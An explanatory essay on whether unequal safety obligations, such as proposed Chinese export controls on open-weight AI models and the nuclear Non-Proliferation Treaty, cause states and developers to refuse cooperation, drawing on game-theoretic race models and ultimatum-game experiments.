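# Do unequal safety obligations undermine cooperation on securing dangerous AI capabilities?

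## What counts as an unequal safety obligation, and what the question asks

A safety obligation is a duty, legal or voluntary, to test, protect, restrict or withhold a dangerous technology. Governments have imposed such duties on nuclear material for decades and have recently begun to impose them on advanced AI. These duties rarely burden everyone equally, and a state or company that thinks it carries more than its share often gives this as its reason for refusing to join a security arrangement. Its critics tend to reply that the reason is a pretext. The question is whether a sense of unequal treatment causes actors to refuse these arrangements, or whether they would have refused anyway.

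### A ban on publishing model weights

Suppose a government forbids anyone to publish the weights of an AI model above a set level of capability. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access through an API, a connection that carries a customer's requests to the developer's servers and the answers back. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that users can run these models on their own machines and adapt them.

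The ban is worded the same for every developer. A closed developer carries on as before because it never planned to release its weights, but an open-weight developer loses the product it gives away to win users. Most of China's leading AI companies are open-weight developers. They have given up revenue in exchange for worldwide adoption and a trusted name, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

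Nobody has enacted exactly this rule, but it is not far-fetched. In July, Lambert's *6 months to live for open models* (2026) predicted that Washington would soon ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models much more capable than that summer's best. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reported that Washington had issued no blanket ban by mid-October. The nearest thing to the imagined rule is a draft that two Chinese ministries published on 16 October 2026, which would require a licence to export the weights of certain large models. It covers models that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters (weights), or rank in the world's top ten on certain measures. Customers abroad could still use these models through an API or an app, but running them on infrastructure abroad would need permission. Akin's *New Chinese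 Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists an exemption for technology already in the public domain and a possible "automatic authorization" for open-source releases, so it is unclear how much the rule would restrict open-weight developers. In December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal.

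The thresholds in the draft show how a rule that is worded the same for all developers can still affect some more than others. By ChinaTalk's count, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations (the largest had used roughly a fifth of that), but four had passed two trillion parameters. Chinese labs are short of computing power and often build very large networks in which only a small part is active at any moment. A limit on parameters therefore covers some of their models, while a limit on training computation alone would have covered none.

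### What securing a capability involves

Sensitive capabilities are abilities that could cause grave harm in the wrong hands, such as skilled cyberattack or help with biological weapons. Securing them means protecting them from theft, copying, unauthorized use or unsafe release. The case for restricting publication is that a developer loses control of a model once others can download it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor requests, slow down or cut off a suspicious customer, and repair a safeguard that fails. It can do none of this after publication because, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, nobody can revoke a download or limit the use of a model on someone else's hardware.

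Developers use several safety measures, some more burdensome than others. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, but first carried out security reviews and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems. The American company Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and lets selected organizations use it for defensive work.

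Closed models also leak. One way is through distillation, which means training another model on a closed model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Zhou describes Anthropic's countermeasures, which include stopping users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Lambert adds that outsiders gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a small private test. Developers can therefore secure closed models better than open ones, but the difference is one of degree, as opponents of a ban on open weights emphasize.

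### Four kinds of asymmetry

The publication ban applies the same rule to everyone but burdens some more than others. People also call three other arrangements "unfair", and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the rest.

A rule is unequal when its wording treats actors differently. US officials considered placing Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, which, according to SiliconANGLE, would in effect have barred American companies from those labs' models without a licence. A US Commerce Department order of June 2026, recorded in a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026), also distinguished by nationality, barring foreign parties from two AI models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed instead that every model, whatever its country of origin, must pass the same safety tests to enter the American market. That would remove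 the unequal rule, but the burden might still be unequal if the tests were harder for open-weight models to pass.

Access to benefits is unequal when only some parties get what the rule protects. An organization that is not allowed to use Mythos Preview faces the same attackers as one that is, but with weaker tools. Between countries, the worry is about development. In his reply to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in a US–China dialogue on AI, warned that measures that only restrict could widen technology gaps between countries and raise the cost of entry for late-developing economies.

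Finally, obligations can be unequal because of uneven enforcement or exemptions. At a meeting on 9 June 2026 about the US government's framework for advanced models, a representative of Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, argued that open-source models should have exemptions based on their capabilities, according to a news report that Lambert quotes. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the government's risk review should also apply to open-weight models. An exemption for one developer looks like a penalty to its competitor, and a rule that began as equal can become unequal in this way long after everyone has accepted it.

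All four complaints depend on a comparison, and the disagreement is usually about which comparison to make. An open-weight developer compares itself with a closed developer of equal capability. A regulator may answer that the open-weight developer poses a greater risk, because only it loses control of its model on release, and that a heavier duty is therefore not unequal treatment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants all sufficiently capable models tested to establish whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it.

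Whether unequal obligations undermine cooperation depends more on what the complainant believes than on who is right. Perceived asymmetry is an actor's belief, correct or not, that a rule burdens it more, or benefits it less, than comparable actors. Lambert wrote that Anthropic was "effectively asking for" a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and called its campaign against distillation regulatory capture, meaning the use of regulation to shut out competitors. Later that month Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Even if Lambert was mistaken about Anthropic's aim, his belief could have led him and his readers to oppose the policy.

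### Two complainants

The complaint comes from two sides. One is the actor barred from a capability that others keep, such as a country without nuclear weapons or an AI developer that may not publish what a rival may sell. It objects to being excluded, and asks for access or for an equal sacrifice from those who already have the technology.

The other is a leader that would have to restrain itself first. It already has the capability and fears that rivals will catch up, or that the danger will come from somewhere else. Amodei holds that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. Lambert, who disagrees with him about much else, argues against an American ban on open weights for a related reason, which is that a bad actor can still easily get the same models if China does not ban them.

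Satisfying one complainant can provoke the other. Amodei calls for worldwide testing, and in the same statement he urges the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to keep Chinese models behind American ones. A Chinese official could reasonably read the two proposals together as asking China to share the duties but go without the technology. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant in the dialogue, wants AI nonproliferation to avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and focus on the most catastrophic uses.

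Chan makes a separate point about what he calls "safety arbitrage". If American and Chinese guardrails differ, criminals and terrorists can use whichever system restricts them least. Uneven rules would then weaken security even if nobody resented them or refused to join. That is a reason to want common rules, but it isn't evidence that perceived asymmetry makes anyone refuse to join.

### The nuclear bargain

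The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is explicitly unequal, and nearly every state has joined it. The 2013 essay *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* says it is difficult to find a security regime whose future depends more on debates about equity. Much of the evidence on unequal obligations therefore comes from this treaty.

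The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, divides states by whether they had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that had (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) are nuclear-weapon states. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, but the treaty sets no date for them to give up their own. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. It must also accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, a duty the treaty does not place on the five. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

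Two of the treaty's promises favour the states without nuclear weapons. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and parties that are able to help must cooperate in spreading the technology. Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament, but it sets no timetable. The treaty is hard to amend because all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board must consent.

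How unequal the bargain is depends on how much weight a state gives to those two promises. *Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, describes a view common among Western specialists that the treaty exists to stop the spread of weapons and that the other promises are secondary, or even a design flaw. Many non-nuclear states hold that all three parts are equal and that they accepted the first in return for the other two. On this view, a nuclear-weapon state that keeps its arsenal indefinitely has broken its side of the bargain. Miller and colleagues found no sign that any of the five intended to disarm within a politically relevant period.

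The other asymmetries came from later practice. Some Western experts want to stop trade in technologies with a direct weapons use, such as uranium enrichment. A general halt would barely affect a state that already has a plant but would severely restrict one that does not, so an equal rule would again impose an unequal burden. Many non-nuclear states also see it as a withdrawal of the benefit that Article IV promised them. The best-known exemption is India's. India never signed the treaty and built nuclear weapons outside it, but a 2005 agreement with the United States opened the way to civil nuclear trade while letting India keep its weapons and choose which of its sites inspectors could see. Many members concluded that India had received most of the advantages of membership and almost none of the duties. Arab states make a similar complaint about Israel, which has also never signed. Israel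 breaks no treaty rule by staying out, but they object to the pressure on members to accept new limits while Israel faces almost none.

### What refusal looks like

"Undermining cooperation" could mean several things, and evidence about one may not carry over to another. Four outcomes need explaining:

- Refusing to join, as India has done with the NPT. Leaving belongs here too, since the state ends up without the duty.
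- Joining but breaking the rules. North Korea signed in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its nuclear facilities was inaccurate, and a year later the IAEA's board declared it in breach.
- Joining and keeping the existing rules but refusing further duties. Some NPT members have never accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.
- Blocking new rules for everyone. At the NPT review conference of 2010, Arab states made clear that they would withhold agreement to a final document unless it met their demands on the Middle East.

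The difference between refusing a further duty and blocking a rule matters most where decisions need consensus, because a single dissatisfied member can stop the others. In AI policy, blocking may happen earlier, before there is an agreement to join. For example, Lambert urged supporters of open models to concede nothing on distillation.

A grievance might strongly affect one of these outcomes and not another. Near-universal membership shows that unequal rules do not by themselves keep most states out of a treaty, but such rules might still make members unwilling to do more after they join. The Arab League told an NPT meeting in 2009 that failure to bring every state into the treaty, and to carry out a 1995 resolution on the Middle East, would be an "insurmountable obstacle" to new commitments for many members. The League was directly claiming that inequality causes states to refuse, though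 its members had an interest in saying so.

### What would show that the perception is the cause

A government's claim that it refused a rule because the rule was unfair is weak evidence of its motive, since citing unfairness sounds better than admitting that it wants to keep its options open. Miller and colleagues also caution that rivalries between states spill over into the treaty's business, so hostility to the country proposing a rule, for example, may lead a government both to complain about the rule and to reject it.

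Better evidence would show that actors that perceive an asymmetry refuse more often than similar actors that do not. The actors would have to be similar in whatever else could lead to refusal, including the threats a state faces, its alliances, its technical ability, and how much it would lose by complying. For example, a developer whose whole business is open weights will complain about a publication ban and resist it, but the cost of the ban could explain both, even without a sense of unfairness. A record of the complaint from before the decision would also be useful, since a complaint that appears only afterwards may be an excuse.

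Second, refusal should end when the inequality shrinks and nothing else changes. It is hard to change only the inequality. If negotiators lighten the complainant's duty, the arrangement becomes more equal, but the complainant may accept because its own burden is lighter. Compensation creates the same problem. A cleaner test is to leave the complainant's duty unchanged and increase everyone else's. If the complainant then accepts a burden it had refused, the weight of that burden cannot have been its only objection.

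Even that trial has to be read differently for the two complainants. A non-nuclear state gains little security when the five nuclear powers open their own civil plants to the same inspectors, so if it then accepts wider inspections, that would suggest its objection was about fairness or standing. An AI company that accepts a release limit once its rivals face one is also safer from being overtaken. Its earlier refusal did depend on the unequal duty, but the reason may have been fear of falling behind rather than resentment. If a complainant gets the equal treatment it asked for and still refuses, the asymmetry was probably not the reason for its refusal.

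## Why unequal duties might cause refusal, and the rival explanations

Suppose two countries, A and B, negotiate an agreement to secure a dangerous technology. A has the better technology and would gain more from the agreement. B would gain too, but it complains that the terms are unequal and stays out. At least five explanations fit B's behaviour, and they differ on what would persuade B to join.

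| Account | Why B stays out | What would bring B in |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | B minds unequal terms enough to give up a gain rather than accept them | More equal terms, or a better reason for the inequality |
| Relative gains | B fears what A will do with its larger gain | A smaller gap, or less hostility |
| Assurance problem | B would accept the limit if it trusted A to keep to it as well | Evidence that A complies |
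| Bargaining | B expects to win better terms by holding out | Payment, or proof that no better offer is coming |
| Rationalization | B has another reason and would refuse equal terms too | Removing that other reason |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same government. Its diplomats may resent the terms while its generals worry about A's power. It still helps to distinguish the explanations, because a remedy for one motive may do nothing about another.

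### Paying to avoid unequal terms

The fairness account requires an actor that will give something up to avoid being treated worse than others. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for such an actor. For B, in its dealings with A, it is:

U_B = x_B − a·max(x_A − x_B, 0) − b·max(x_B − x_A, 0)

Here x_A and x_B are what A and B receive in material terms, and U_B is how much B values the outcome overall. The expression max(x_A − x_B, 0) is how far B is behind A, or zero if B is level or ahead. The last expression is how far B is ahead of A, or zero if B is level or behind. The number a is how much B minds each unit of being behind, and b is how much it minds each unit of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that a is at least as large as b. For a purely self-interested B, both are zero.

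In a simple example, each side gets 1 without an agreement, while with one A gets 8 and B gets 3. If B cares only about its own payoff, it joins, because 3 is more than 1. But if B also loses a = 0.5 for each unit it is behind A, it values joining at 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gets by staying out. B therefore refuses, giving up a material gain of 2. With these payoffs, it refuses whenever a is above 0.4. Many people also give up material gains in laboratory bargaining games.

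A can fix this by paying B an amount t. B then receives 3 + t and A keeps 8 − t, so the gap shrinks by 2t. B now values joining at 0.5 + 2t, which is more than 1 once t exceeds 0.25. A could instead take on a duty that lowers its own payoff and gives B nothing. Each unit A gives up adds only 0.5 to B's valuation, so A would have to give up more than 1, four times the transfer needed. If B cared only about its own payoff, this sacrifice would not affect its decision.

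It is less clear how well the formula describes states. Their payoffs have no common unit, and it isn't obvious whose dislike of inequality the number a measures. The formula also counts only outcomes, leaving out the reasons for the terms and how the parties reached them, although diplomats often argue about both.

### The same numbers without any sense of fairness

B may refuse even if it does not care about fairness, because it expects A to use its larger gain against it later. In the example, A gains 7 from the agreement and B gains 2. If B subtracts 0.5 from its own gain for every unit by which A gains more, joining is worth −0.5 to B and it refuses. A transfer of more than 0.25 from A to B would make B join. The fairness explanation gives the same values for both.

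The two motives would lead B to react differently if it ended up ahead. If B worried about power, it would welcome its lead, whereas in the Fehr-Schmidt formula being ahead never adds to B's satisfaction and may reduce it. But an actor that complains of unequal duties thinks it is behind, and as long as it stays behind, its reactions to changes in payoffs won't show which motive it has.

Pakistan's case shows how hard these explanations are to tell apart. After India received its exemption from the rules on nuclear trade, Pakistan blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. Nina Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, quotes a Pakistani delegate who called the exemption discriminatory and, in the same sentence, said that it would widen the gap in stockpiles and harm Pakistan's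 security. She counts this as a grievance about injustice, but it is also a typical worry about relative gains.

Changing the justification or the procedure while keeping every payoff the same could separate the motives. For example, A might let B help draft the rule, or give a public reason for the unequal terms that A would also accept if their positions were reversed. If B then joins, fear of A's power cannot explain its earlier refusal, because A is as far ahead as before. The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot explain it either, because it depends only on payoffs. B must have cared about why or how it was asked. If B still refuses, we learn little about its motive, since it may fear A or simply dislike the gap. The trial is also difficult to run cleanly, because helping to draft this rule may give B influence over the next one, which is a payoff.

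The countries a complainant compares itself with can also help show why it objects. Tannenwald reports that South Korean leaders thought it deeply unfair that the United States let Japan and Europe enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel while asking South Korea to do neither. European enrichment plants pose no military threat to South Korea, so the comparison seems to favour the fairness explanation. But South Korea also wanted to become a global nuclear supplier, and it would have competed with some of those countries.

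### Doubt that the other side will comply

Now suppose B doesn't mind inequality but is unsure whether A will comply. If B joins, it gets 3 if A complies and −2 if A cheats, because B has then restrained itself for nothing. Staying out is still worth 1. If B thinks A will comply with probability p, it values joining at 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2. This is at least 1 when p is at least 0.6, so B joins if it thinks that A is at least that likely to comply.

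If B sees a 50% chance that A will comply, it values joining at 0.5, the same as the B that minded inequality. Both refuse, and both may complain that the deal is one-sided. Inspections that raised B's confidence in A from 50% to 70% would bring in the doubtful B but not the resentful one, which never doubted A's compliance. A transfer of 0.3 would bring in only the resentful B. The doubtful B would need a transfer of at least 0.5, which it would have to receive even if A cheated.

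Inspections can also limit the damage from cheating. If they caught it early enough for B to end up with 0 instead of −2, B would need only about 33% confidence in A before joining.

Complaints from the leader often take this form. A reply to some of Tannenwald's earlier work, published by the Carnegie Council, argues that no nuclear-armed state can accept the loss of relative power from disarming while another does not, so disarmament has to be verifiably complete. The objection combines a relative-gains motive with an assurance problem, and verification could address only the assurance problem.

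A government may call an agreement unfair because it doubts that others will comply. Cecilia Albin, whose study of international negotiations Tannenwald draws on, found that parties to arms control agreements often associate fairness with procedures that detect and deter breaches. A government with this complaint may therefore want better inspections, and more equal terms might not satisfy it.

### The complaint as a demand for payment

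A self-interested B that trusts A may still turn down 3 because it hopes to get more. The agreement is worth 11 in total, so B might hold out for an equal split of 5.5 each. That would take a transfer of 2.5, ten times what the resentful B would need to accept. If A can convince B that 3 is the final offer, the bargaining B should accept and the resentful B should still refuse, so B's response would show which type it is.

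The bargaining account also predicts that complaints will be loudest when other states most need the complainant's consent. In 1995, NPT members had to decide whether to extend the treaty permanently. Egypt and several other Arab states refused to agree unless Israel joined. They let the extension go through without a vote once the conference adopted a resolution calling on all states in the Middle East to join, according to Tannenwald. The resolution did not bring Israel into the treaty or change any member's duties. The Arab states settled for much less than they had asked for, as a bargainer would. But a government acting on principle might also have valued the resolution as a public admission that it was right.

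Payment only works if the complainant expects to receive it. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a technology competition in which a leader tries to pay a laggard to stay out of the race. Regular payments fail because the leader pulls further ahead while the laggard stays out. Once the laggard is too far behind to compete, the leader has no reason to keep paying, so a laggard that foresees this will reject the deal. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

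Stafford and Trager found that a different trade can hold, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares its other discoveries. The laggard then keeps up well enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep sharing. The trade can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very far behind cannot force the leader to trade.

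They present the NPT's offer of civilian nuclear technology as one side of such a trade. If that is right, a non-nuclear state that protests when suppliers restrict enrichment technology may be objecting that the suppliers have stopped keeping their side of it. The state would have reason to withhold further cooperation even if it felt no resentment.

### Tannenwald and Ford on the nuclear treaty

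Tannenwald defends the fairness account. She defines fairness as treating like cases alike, and argues that states will tolerate unequal rules if there is a principled basis for the difference. In the NPT that basis was the promise of disarmament, which meant the inequality had to end eventually. On her account, non-nuclear states tolerated the arrangement during the Cold War but lost patience afterwards, when they began to suspect that the five nuclear powers meant to keep their weapons for good.

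Tannenwald expects these states to stay in the treaty but refuse additional duties, such as stronger inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and international control of nuclear fuel production. She also thinks they will care less about violations by others, including Iran and North Korea.

Her condition that the inequality be principled is better evidence of a fairness motive than her condition that it be temporary. A better reason for an unequal rule doesn't change anyone's payoffs. But a government that thought only about power would also prefer a temporary disadvantage to a permanent one, because a credible end date changes what it can expect to have in twenty years.

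Herrera and Hymans (2011), in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a Conditional Norm*, doubt that the inequality has to be temporary. They point out that the treaty flourished even though the nuclear powers never kept their side of the bargain. One American delegate to the negotiations called the treaty "one of the greatest con games of modern times". They argue that states can come to regard different rules for different countries as proper. Their main example is Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, who told a conference of non-nuclear states in 1968 that giving up the bomb was the courageous and honourable choice. This made the lesser status a source of pride without changing any duty in the treaty. Herrera and Hymans therefore expect the norm to survive more or less indefinitely even if the five nuclear powers keep their arsenals. They share Tannenwald's concern about India's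 exemption, because unequal rules lose their force if a country can choose which set applies to it.

Christopher Ford, who has studied the NPT as a scholar and worked on it as an American diplomat, is the most direct critic of the fairness account. In his 2011 Hudson Institute essay *Haves and Have-Nots*, he argued that nuclear weapons threaten so many lives that the fairness of their distribution hardly matters, and that an unequal arrangement is good enough if it prevents a catastrophe. This moral argument leaves open whether resentment makes states refuse. Ford expected complaints of unfairness to keep affecting diplomacy, whether they came from "genuine resentment" or served as a "cynical rationalization" for seeking dangerous capabilities. Tannenwald quotes only the second phrase and says some conservative critics see the complaints as nothing more than that.

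In *Evaluating the NPT*, Ford (2014) reviewed countries that had sought nuclear weapons or given them up, and concluded that changes in regime and in perceived threats had influenced their decisions much more than the treaty had. Governments that abandoned a weapons programme often joined the NPT to mark a decision they had already made for other reasons. Elsewhere, Ford endorsed a 1968 British government paper's point that the treaty chiefly benefits non-nuclear countries, because it protects them from their non-nuclear rivals acquiring the bomb. The treaty gives a non-nuclear country the same duties as these rivals, though not the same duties as the United States.

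Much of this disagreement arises because Ford and Tannenwald look at different outcomes. Ford's evidence concerns decisions to build or give up nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's concerns members that do not want the bomb but still refuse new duties. Security could explain the decisions Ford studied, and resentment could explain many of the refusals Tannenwald describes.

Tannenwald's best reply to the rationalization account is that many states with no interest in nuclear weapons make the same complaint. These states aren't hiding a wish for weapons, but they could have other hidden motives, because inspections cost money and can expose commercial secrets, and a ban on enrichment closes off an industry. She accepts that security threats and economic interests may contribute, but maintains that members refuse the new duties because they think them unfair, not because they think them ineffective.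 That comparison leaves out cost, since an effective measure can still be expensive for the state that adopts it. She also relies heavily on what diplomats said, such as a Brazilian delegate's appeal to "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between the two classes of state.

The rationalization account fits some complaints well. The treaty let France and China keep their nuclear weapons, yet according to Herrera and Hymans both rejected it as discriminatory and did not join until 1992. They cannot have stayed out because the treaty burdened them more than others. Their example does not show that complaints from countries the treaty barred from having nuclear weapons were insincere. Progress on disarmament would be one way to test those countries' sincerity, though Ford (2010), in *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, contended that past progress had produced very little cooperation.

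### Models of AI races between unequal developers

Several researchers have built mathematical models of races to develop a powerful and dangerous technology. None of the models below includes resentment, so they show how much refusal is possible without it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by choosing a lower safety level. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams do not care who wins, and at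 e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, or full safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. At that level, the runner-up no longer gains by cutting corners to overtake. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. A bigger lead or less enmity would make the race safer.

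Armstrong and colleagues did not examine rules that bind only some teams, but their payoffs let us calculate what such rules would do. The table uses the same two-team example and a rule that requires full safety (s = 1).

| Whom the rule binds | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| The leader only | about 0.35 | about 0.7 | about 30% |
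| The runner-up only | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

When the rule binds only the leader, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.7. A disaster is less likely than with no rule, but the leader loses the race and its payoff falls from 0.6 to about 0.35. The leader will therefore refuse this rule, but accept it if it also binds the runner-up. A leader can thus object to restraining itself while its rivals do not, even if it has no sense of unfairness. If the leader doubted that the runner-up would comply, a rule that bound both on paper would not be enough to win its agreement.

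In the model, the runner-up does better under a rule that binds it alone than under no rule, because a leader that nobody can overtake has no reason to cut corners. Its payoff is the same as if the rule bound both, so a runner-up that accepted the equal rule but refused the one-sided rule would be objecting to something other than its payoff. In an actual race, it might have better reasons to refuse. The model ends with the first success, so the runner-up gives up no chance of catching up later. The model also assumes that safety only slows the leader down, but a real leader might skimp on safety to save money, even with no rival close behind.

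In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race that unfolds over time to study how dangerous it is for one side to be behind. Two states advance by chance through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. At the third level of knowledge the technology is safe. Losing the race harms a state less than a disaster would, and the harm from losing grows with the enmity between the states.

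Whether a laggard is dangerous depends on its enmity towards the leader and its chance of winning with inferior technology. If either is low, the laggard waits, and catching up raises the risk. If both are high, the laggard gambles on technology it does not yet understand, and catching up lowers the risk because it can then compete with a version it understands better. Greater enmity never makes the race safer in this model. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

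A rule that shuts a rival out of a technology may keep a weak or friendly laggard out of the race, but it can give a capable and hostile one more reason to take risks. In Stafford and colleagues' model, that laggard's defiance comes entirely from how bad losing would be for it, though an observer might attribute it to resentment at being excluded. They warn against concluding that outsiders should help laggards catch up, and suggest that reducing enmity may do more good.

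They also found that safer technology can increase the overall danger. In one of their examples with low enmity, a laggard can be willing to wait when the most powerful version available to it carries a disaster risk of about 17% to 20%. If safety research brings that risk below 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage. A leader that shares partial safety knowledge to win a laggard's cooperation could therefore make a disaster more likely.

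Verification has a similar complication, because inspections that show whether a rival is complying may also show how advanced it is. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster in that case and 67% when all capabilities are public. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability and cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In their model, public information is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each side had kept the rule.

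Keeping capabilities secret has its own drawback, because states then act on guesses about their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state which overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability, and so run a greater risk than if it knew the truth. A leading state might then refuse to restrain itself because it fears a competitor that is in fact far behind.

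## Experiments and surveys on unequal burdens

Researchers can test how individuals respond to unequal terms by changing how a sum of money is split or altering one feature of an imagined agreement. The results show whether people will give something up to avoid unequal terms, and roughly how much. Researchers cannot run the same kind of trial on governments by offering some an equal treaty and others an unequal one, then counting who signs.

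### Turning down money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing.

People rarely play this way. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders rejected 16% of the offers. Responders rejected lower offers more often.

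When strangers play the ultimatum game once and anonymously, several of the rival explanations for refusal don't apply. The responder has no reason to fear what the proposer will do with a larger share, no promise to doubt, and no second round in which to win a better offer. That leaves a dislike of the unequal split, but not necessarily a concern for fairness, because a spiteful responder who wants the other player to have less would also refuse.

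The amount at stake also affects whether people reject low offers. Many people who would refuse 1% of ten dollars might accept 1% of ten million. Earlier experiments had found that responders hardly changed their behaviour as the sums grew. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues used much larger sums and a design that produced more low offers, and found that rejection rates fell towards zero as the stakes rose.

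This counts against the fairness account, since an agreement that prevents a catastrophe is worth far more than any prize in a laboratory experiment. But an official who refuses a treaty does not personally bear most of the loss. A minister who turns down a deal worth billions to the country may lose nothing, and may even become more popular at home.

Refusal also has a different effect in the game than in most treaties. A responder who says no takes away the proposer's money as well as their own, while a country that stays out of a treaty usually gives up only its own gain, because the other members can go ahead without it. The game is a closer match for negotiations that need consensus.

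### Experienced negotiators

Diplomats' bargaining experience might make them play more like the self-interested responder. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014) with 102 Americans who had an average of 21 years' experience. The group included 67 people from government, among them former members of Congress and officials from the State Department and the Treasury, as well as 27 senior corporate strategists and 8 people from think tanks or other non-governmental organizations.

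Each person played for a $100 prize, once as proposer and once as a responder who named the lowest offer they would accept. Elites knew they were playing other elites. The comparison groups were students and, in LeVeck and colleagues' appendix, workers from an online labour market.

| Group | People | Average minimum accepted | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 132 | $25 | $39 |
| Online workers | 1,007 | $27 | $43 |
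| Policy and business elites | 102 | $31 | $43 |

The elites therefore demanded more than either of the other groups. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a minimum of $25 corresponds to a value of 0.5 for a, the dislike of being behind, and a minimum of $31 corresponds to about 0.8. Someone with either value would refuse the 8-to-3 agreement in the earlier example.

Holding out cost the players very little, however, because LeVeck and colleagues paid out on only one randomly chosen game. An elite player had at best about a 2% chance of receiving any money, so refusing $30 meant giving up less than a dollar on average. Given what Andersen and colleagues found about stakes, these minimums may be a poor guide to how the same people would act with a great deal to lose.

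The reason the elites asked for more is also unclear. They were more patient than the students and better at anticipating other players' moves, but people with those traits tended to accept lower offers. Experience is a more likely explanation, because elites with more years in their field set higher minimums. Age alone probably does not explain this, since age made much less difference among the online workers. LeVeck and colleagues suggest that professionals learn to demand more, or that people who demand more are more likely to reach senior positions.

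Either would make the higher minimum partly a bargaining habit. A negotiator who expects an offer of about $43 risks little by refusing anything below $31, and could do so without feeling strongly about inequality. LeVeck and colleagues themselves cite research that found no link between rejecting low offers and behaving generously in other games.

They nevertheless think their result helps explain the long deadlock over climate change, where poorer countries have rejected agreements they considered inequitable. In their view, even a very unequal agreement would leave nearly every country better off than none. David Victor, one of the authors, complains in UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All* that scholars have tended to treat such objections as "cheap talk". But the climate talks also led rich countries to promise large transfers to poorer ones, so the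 objections could also have come from self-interested governments holding out for payment.

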